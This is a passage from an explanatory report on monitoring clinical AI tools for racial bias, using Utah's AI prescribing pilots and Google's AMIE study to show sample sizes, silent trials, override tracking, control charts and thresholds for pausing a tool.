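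The point about utility has some merit, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read 31 facts about a piece of software. But the people who choose a hospital's software have more time and need the information more. ONC also proposed removing the requirement when it had applied for only about a year, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit.

HHS objects to liability for unequal effects on different grounds, arguing that it goes beyond the Civil Rights Act and encourages organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Its civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said HHS would not pressure doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

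Supporters of stricter rules reply that discrimination can do harm without anyone intending it. When the Justice Department dropped its own protections against unequal effects, the National Health Law Program (NHeLP), a legal advocacy group, argued that these rules had let communities challenge delays in treatment and reduced access to care without proving explicit intent. HHS defended the 2024 rule on decision tools as a balance, and the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* describes it as an effort to ensure responsible use of the tools, not to hinder them.

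On medical AI, NHeLP has the better argument, because most of the faults found so far, including the one in the 2019 care algorithm, involve no intent to discriminate. HHS's worry is more reasonable when the remedy itself uses race, such as a lower threshold for rating Black patients as urgent. But many remedies, such as changing what the care algorithm predicted, don't use race.

Rules based on intent may also discourage testing. If a hospital measures a racial gap in a tool's performance and keeps using the tool, a lawyer or investigator could use that finding against it. A hospital that never tests avoids creating this evidence. Requiring every hospital to test its tools would remove that advantage.

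## Monitoring a model once patients depend on it

Testing a model before use covers only one configuration and a limited set of cases. The vendor may later change the model, and the hospital's patients may differ from those in the test. European rules will require developers to monitor high-risk tools from 2028, and US rules call for reasonable efforts from hospitals, but neither specifies how many patients to check or what result should make a hospital stop using a model. In two recent deployments, doctors checked the AI's work closely, but neither monitoring plan was likely to reveal a racial gap unless it was very large.

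### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes acne creams to adults without an office visit. Patients upload photographs of their face and the software chooses from a list of approved treatments, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the software has issued them. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

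The state's description is a little different. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to weekly reviews once physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases and the software has missed no "hard stops". Hard stops are rules that make the software refuse a patient or hand them to a doctor, for example because of pregnancy or severe acne. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

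Skin tone is the obvious thing to check, because redness is harder to see on dark skin and earlier models that diagnosed skin disease from photographs did worse on it. Suppose 5% of Nolla's patients have dark skin, and physicians reject 12% of the AI's prescriptions for them and 4% for everyone else. The first 600 patients would include about 30 with dark skin, and physicians would reject three or four of their prescriptions. But even at the normal 4% rate, there would be about a 12% chance of three or more rejections. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, Nolla would need about 130 patients with dark skin, or 2,600 in all.

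The 95% threshold could miss an even larger gap. If 5% of prescriptions were for patients with dark skin, and physicians agreed with 76% of those and 96% of the rest, overall agreement would still be 95%. A physician looking at the same photographs may also miss the redness and agree with a wrong answer.

In another of the state's pilots, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The company could originally move to lighter oversight after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office changed the rule to require 250 for each group of drugs. A similar rule for groups of patients would stop good results for the majority from hiding bad ones for a minority.

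The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's list of what companies in the state's pilots report includes agreement rates, hard stops, referrals to doctors and complaints, but doesn't mention race or skin tone. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla give outside auditors individual patients' data if it removes anything that identifies the patients. A photograph of a face identifies a patient, so Nolla would probably have to record skin tone separately for the auditors to use it.

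Nolla could check for a gap sooner by using older cases. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If clinicians reviewed those cases and 5% involved dark skin, the 500 or so reviews of dark skin cases would be more than enough to detect the gap in the example. Meanwhile, the pilot limits the harm an unnoticed gap could do because the AI can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

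### A supervised chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google tested its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if the patient became distressed or the conversation seemed likely to cause harm, but never had to stop one. The doctor due to see the patient then received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

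Two patients missed their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's lists read the charts of the other 98 and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients.

About 48 of the 98 patients were White, 25 Black, 8 Hispanic and 5 Asian. The main results don't compare AMIE's accuracy for these groups, and a comparison would have had little statistical power. If AMIE listed the right diagnosis for 90% of White patients, the study would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the figure for Black patients was about 60% or lower. The lack of safety stops is also weak evidence that AMIE is safe for small groups. With none in 25 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 11%, and with none in eight, as high as 31%.

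The study also excluded many patients for whom a chatbot might do worse. Participants needed English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a device other than a phone. Even so, about 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of trouble with their devices. Brodeur and colleagues tested whether AMIE was safe and practical enough to study further, and 98 patients are a reasonable number for that, but a hospital that wanted to know whether AMIE worked equally well for everyone would need a different study.

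### How many patients it takes

Suppose a triage tool under-triages 15% of the emergencies in one racial group and 10% of those in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the number of true emergencies needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The second bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, here 0.05, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many emergencies.

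If the smaller group makes up 5% of patients and one visit in ten is an emergency, five of every 1,000 visits are emergencies in that group. Collecting 680 of them takes about 136,000 visits, or nearly three years at a hospital with 50,000 emergency department visits a year. Using all the emergencies in the larger group, instead of only 680, cuts the total to about 83,000 visits, or 20 months.

Ten hospitals of that size could together collect data on 136,000 visits in 14 weeks, but they would have to configure the tool and define under-triage in the same way. They should compare patients within each hospital before combining the results. If the tool works badly for everyone at a hospital with mostly Black patients, the combined figures will show a racial gap even if the tool performs equally well across races within each hospital. That gap still harms Black patients, but the remedy is to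 fix the tool at that hospital.

A hospital working alone can combine data from several years only if the tool stays the same. AMIE changed in less than eight months. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but the study's results combine two configurations, each used by about 50 patients.

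Hospitals can also use measures that don't depend on rare events, such as how often doctors overrule a triage tool. Doctors can do this on any visit, so detecting a gap between rates of 15% and 10% takes about 13,600 visits, a tenth as many.

### Starting with a silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on its own patients as they arrive but hides the answers from the staff treating them. It can then compare the answers with what happened to the patients, separately for each racial group. This tests the tool on the hospital's real notes, including their gaps and sceptical wording. Because staff don't see the answers, the tool can't influence the outcomes used to judge it.

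Google's study included something close to a silent trial. AMIE wrote treatment plans that neither patients nor their doctors saw, and other physicians rated them alongside the doctors' plans without knowing which was which. Their ratings did not differ significantly for safety or appropriateness, but they rated AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective. A hospital could make the same comparison for each racial group.

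The length of a silent trial should depend on how many emergencies each group has had, not on a fixed number of weeks. The hospital needs someone outside the treating team to review the tool's answers promptly, because the tool may flag an emergency that staff have missed. A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the tool's advice, and it can't fully test a chatbot that interviews patients, because the patients see its questions.

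### Repeating paired prompts after every change

Before the tool goes live, the hospital should build a fixed set of paired prompts from its own cases and keep them private. Some should use indirect cues to race, and some should be cases where doctors have agreed that the answer ought to change. The hospital should rerun the whole set whenever the model, its instructions, its settings or the surrounding software changes.

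Suppose the set has 200 cases, each with a Black and a White version, and the hospital runs every version ten times, producing 4,000 answers. At five cents an answer, a made-up but plausible price, each round would cost $200. Even if every decision were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the 90% confidence interval for the average racial gap in these cases would extend only about 2.6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. An estimated gap near zero would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points.

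Vendors don't always announce changes, so the hospital could also run a few of the prompts every day. If the answers suddenly differ by more than the noise floor, something has probably changed, and the hospital should run the full set.

Because the test set stays the same, any new gap must come from the configuration or random variation. But the test set can't reveal faults in the patients' own records, such as missing diagnoses, so the hospital also has to monitor real cases.

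### Error rates and overrides by group

Once staff can see the tool's answers, the hospital should track its error rates for each racial group. It should also track the override rate, which is the share of the tool's recommendations that doctors reject or change. Overrides are useful because the hospital learns of them immediately, but equal override rates can hide unequal harm. In this invented example, each group has 100 seriously ill patients:

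| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged by the tool | 10 | 20 |
| Under-triage corrected by a doctor | 8 | 8 |
| Under-triage that nobody corrects | 2 | 12 |

Doctors overrule the tool equally often for Black and White patients, yet its errors go uncorrected for six times as many Black patients as White patients. To find such a gap, the hospital has to check some of the recommendations that doctors accepted.

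Monitoring also has to record whether doctors read the model's recommendations, because a doctor who hasn't seen a recommendation can't be counted as agreeing with it. In Google's study of AMIE, doctors filled in surveys about 60 of the visits and reported for 16 of them that they had not had a chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary.

In Utah's Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended prescription renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. In the first phase, physicians also reviewed every renewal it recommended. They agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since doctors differ too, but it can't reveal a blind spot that the doctors and the AI share. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s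 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also cautions that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

Utah collected basic safety figures first and planned to measure effects on specific groups of patients later, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It makes sense to analyse small groups later, when there are more patients. But the companies should record race from the first day, because they may not be able to recover it afterwards.

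### Control charts

Error and override rates vary by chance. A control chart helps a hospital tell when a change is probably real. Staff plot the rate each month and draw limits three standard errors above and below its usual level. They investigate any month when the rate falls outside the limits.

Suppose doctors usually override 10% of a tool's recommendations for every group. With 1,900 White patients a month, the chart's limits are about 8% and 12%, so the chart would quickly flag a rise to 15%. With 100 Black patients a month, the limits are 1% and 19%, and the chart would take nine or ten months on average to flag the same rise.

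A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses from month to month. For the 100 Black patients, staff could subtract 12.5, which is halfway between the usual 10 overrides and the 15 they want to detect, from each month's count. They add the result to a running total, which they never let fall below zero, and investigate when it passes 9:

| Month | Overrides per 100 Black patients | Added to the total | Running total |
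|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.5 | 10.0 (alarm) |

No single month comes near the ordinary chart's limit of 19. If the true rate were 15%, the cumulative chart would raise an alarm after about four months on average. The hospital should keep a cumulative chart for each group, since a rise in every group at once suggests a general fault rather than racial bias. More charts also produce more false alarms, so the hospital should investigate each alarm before drawing a conclusion.

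### Missing, late and altered data

All of these comparisons require knowing each patient's race, which records often lack. In Google's study, eight of the 98 patients didn't fill in the survey that asked for it. Missing data can hide a gap if patients whose race is unknown fare worse, perhaps because they were too ill to answer questions. Suppose a tool under-triages 8 of 80 seriously ill Black patients whose race is on record, and 6 of another 20 whose race is missing. The hospital would calculate a rate of 10%, but the true rate is 14%. It should report errors for patients of unknown race as a separate group, and ask them for their race again once they have recovered. Software can estimate race from names and addresses, but its mistakes may obscure the gap.

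Some outcomes also arrive late. A missed appendicitis usually becomes obvious within days, while a missed cancer may take years. Hospitals can watch for earlier signs, such as patients who return within three days and need admission. But a patient who goes to another hospital, or can't afford to come back, won't appear in those figures. If that happens more often in one group, the tool will look safer for that group than it is.

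The hardest problem in monitoring a model is that using it changes the outcomes it is judged by. Suppose a model correctly warns that 100 White and 100 Black patients will need intensive care if they aren't treated early, and that early treatment prevents this for half of the patients who get it. Doctors act on 80 of the warnings about White patients and 50 of those about Black patients, so 60 White and 75 Black patients still need intensive care. Judged by these outcomes, the warnings were right for 60% of White patients and 75% of Black patients. The model therefore seems to work better for Black patients because they got worse care.

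Google's study may have had a mild form of this problem. The doctors who settled the final diagnoses had not seen AMIE's lists, but they relied on charts written by doctors who had received them. Doctors who had read AMIE's output reported in 57% of their surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the 52 cases where no test had confirmed the diagnosis. Those cases may have been easier, or some doctors may have adopted AMIE's suggestions.

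A hospital can reduce the problem by recording whether doctors acted on each warning, briefly repeating the silent trial, or having a panel judge cases using only what was known when the patient arrived.

### Reading notes and hearing complaints

Rates can't show that a chatbot has used a disparaging word or left a symptom out of a note, so clinicians need to read a sample of cases. Sampling more heavily from small groups works better than sampling purely at random. In a random 10% sample of a tool's 1,000 monthly cases, clinicians would see about five from a group that makes up 5% of patients. If they instead reviewed all 50 cases from that group and 50 of the others, they would see ten times as many from the smaller group for the same amount of work, though analysts would then have to reweight the results to calculate an overall error rate.

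Reviews mainly take up clinicians' time. At five minutes each, 100 reviews a month take about eight hours. Reviewing all 136,000 visits in the earlier example would take more than 11,000 hours, or more than five doctors working full time for a year. Some services have accepted this kind of workload. Brodeur and colleagues describe a chatbot from the company Alan Health for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. In their own study, one physician watched each conversation and three more rated each case afterwards. That level of review is manageable for 100 patients but probably not for a large hospital system.

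Patients can report problems that clinicians miss, such as a chatbot that misunderstood their English. Utah asks people to send general concerns to its AI office, complaints about a clinician to the licensing division and complaints about deceptive practices to the consumer protection division. A patient may not know which office handles their complaint, so a single contact point that forwards complaints would be easier to use.

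Complaints are a poor measure of racial gaps, however. A Black patient who is told to stay at home can't know that a White patient with the same symptoms would have been told to come in. People who distrust the health system or speak little English may also complain less often. It is better to ask every patient the same questions. Nolla already checks in with its patients every week and could compare their answers by skin tone.

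### When to pause

A hospital should decide in advance what will make it pause a tool, while nobody yet has a result to defend. Utah has such a rule for sudden failures. Companies must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, which immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns every case to physician review. But a racial gap may consist of many ordinary errors, none of them serious enough to trigger that rule. A fuller set of thresholds might look like this:

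| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Has clinicians approve every answer from that day |
| After an update, paired prompts can't rule out a gap larger than the margin | Keeps the previous configuration |
| A control chart raises an alarm for one group | Reviews that group's recent cases, and a sample of others, within a week |
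| The review finds more serious errors in that group | Stops using the tool for that task until the vendor fixes it and it passes a new test |

None of these steps requires a statistically significant gap in missed emergencies, which could take years to appear. In the last step, the hospital should switch the tool off for all patients, because switching it off for only one race would make care differ by race.

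Written thresholds won't settle every dispute, because some are about a pilot's design rather than its error rate. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it, and that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. The board has since set up a working group that gives the state feedback on proposals before the state approves them.

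Pausing can also harm patients, especially those who turned to the tool because they couldn't get an appointment. Returning to human review protects them only if enough clinicians are available. Finding enough is easy for 100 patients, but a service that issued 10,000 prescriptions a week would need about 42 full-time physicians at short notice if two physicians each spent five minutes on every prescription. Before taking on more patients, a company should therefore have to show that it can staff a pause.
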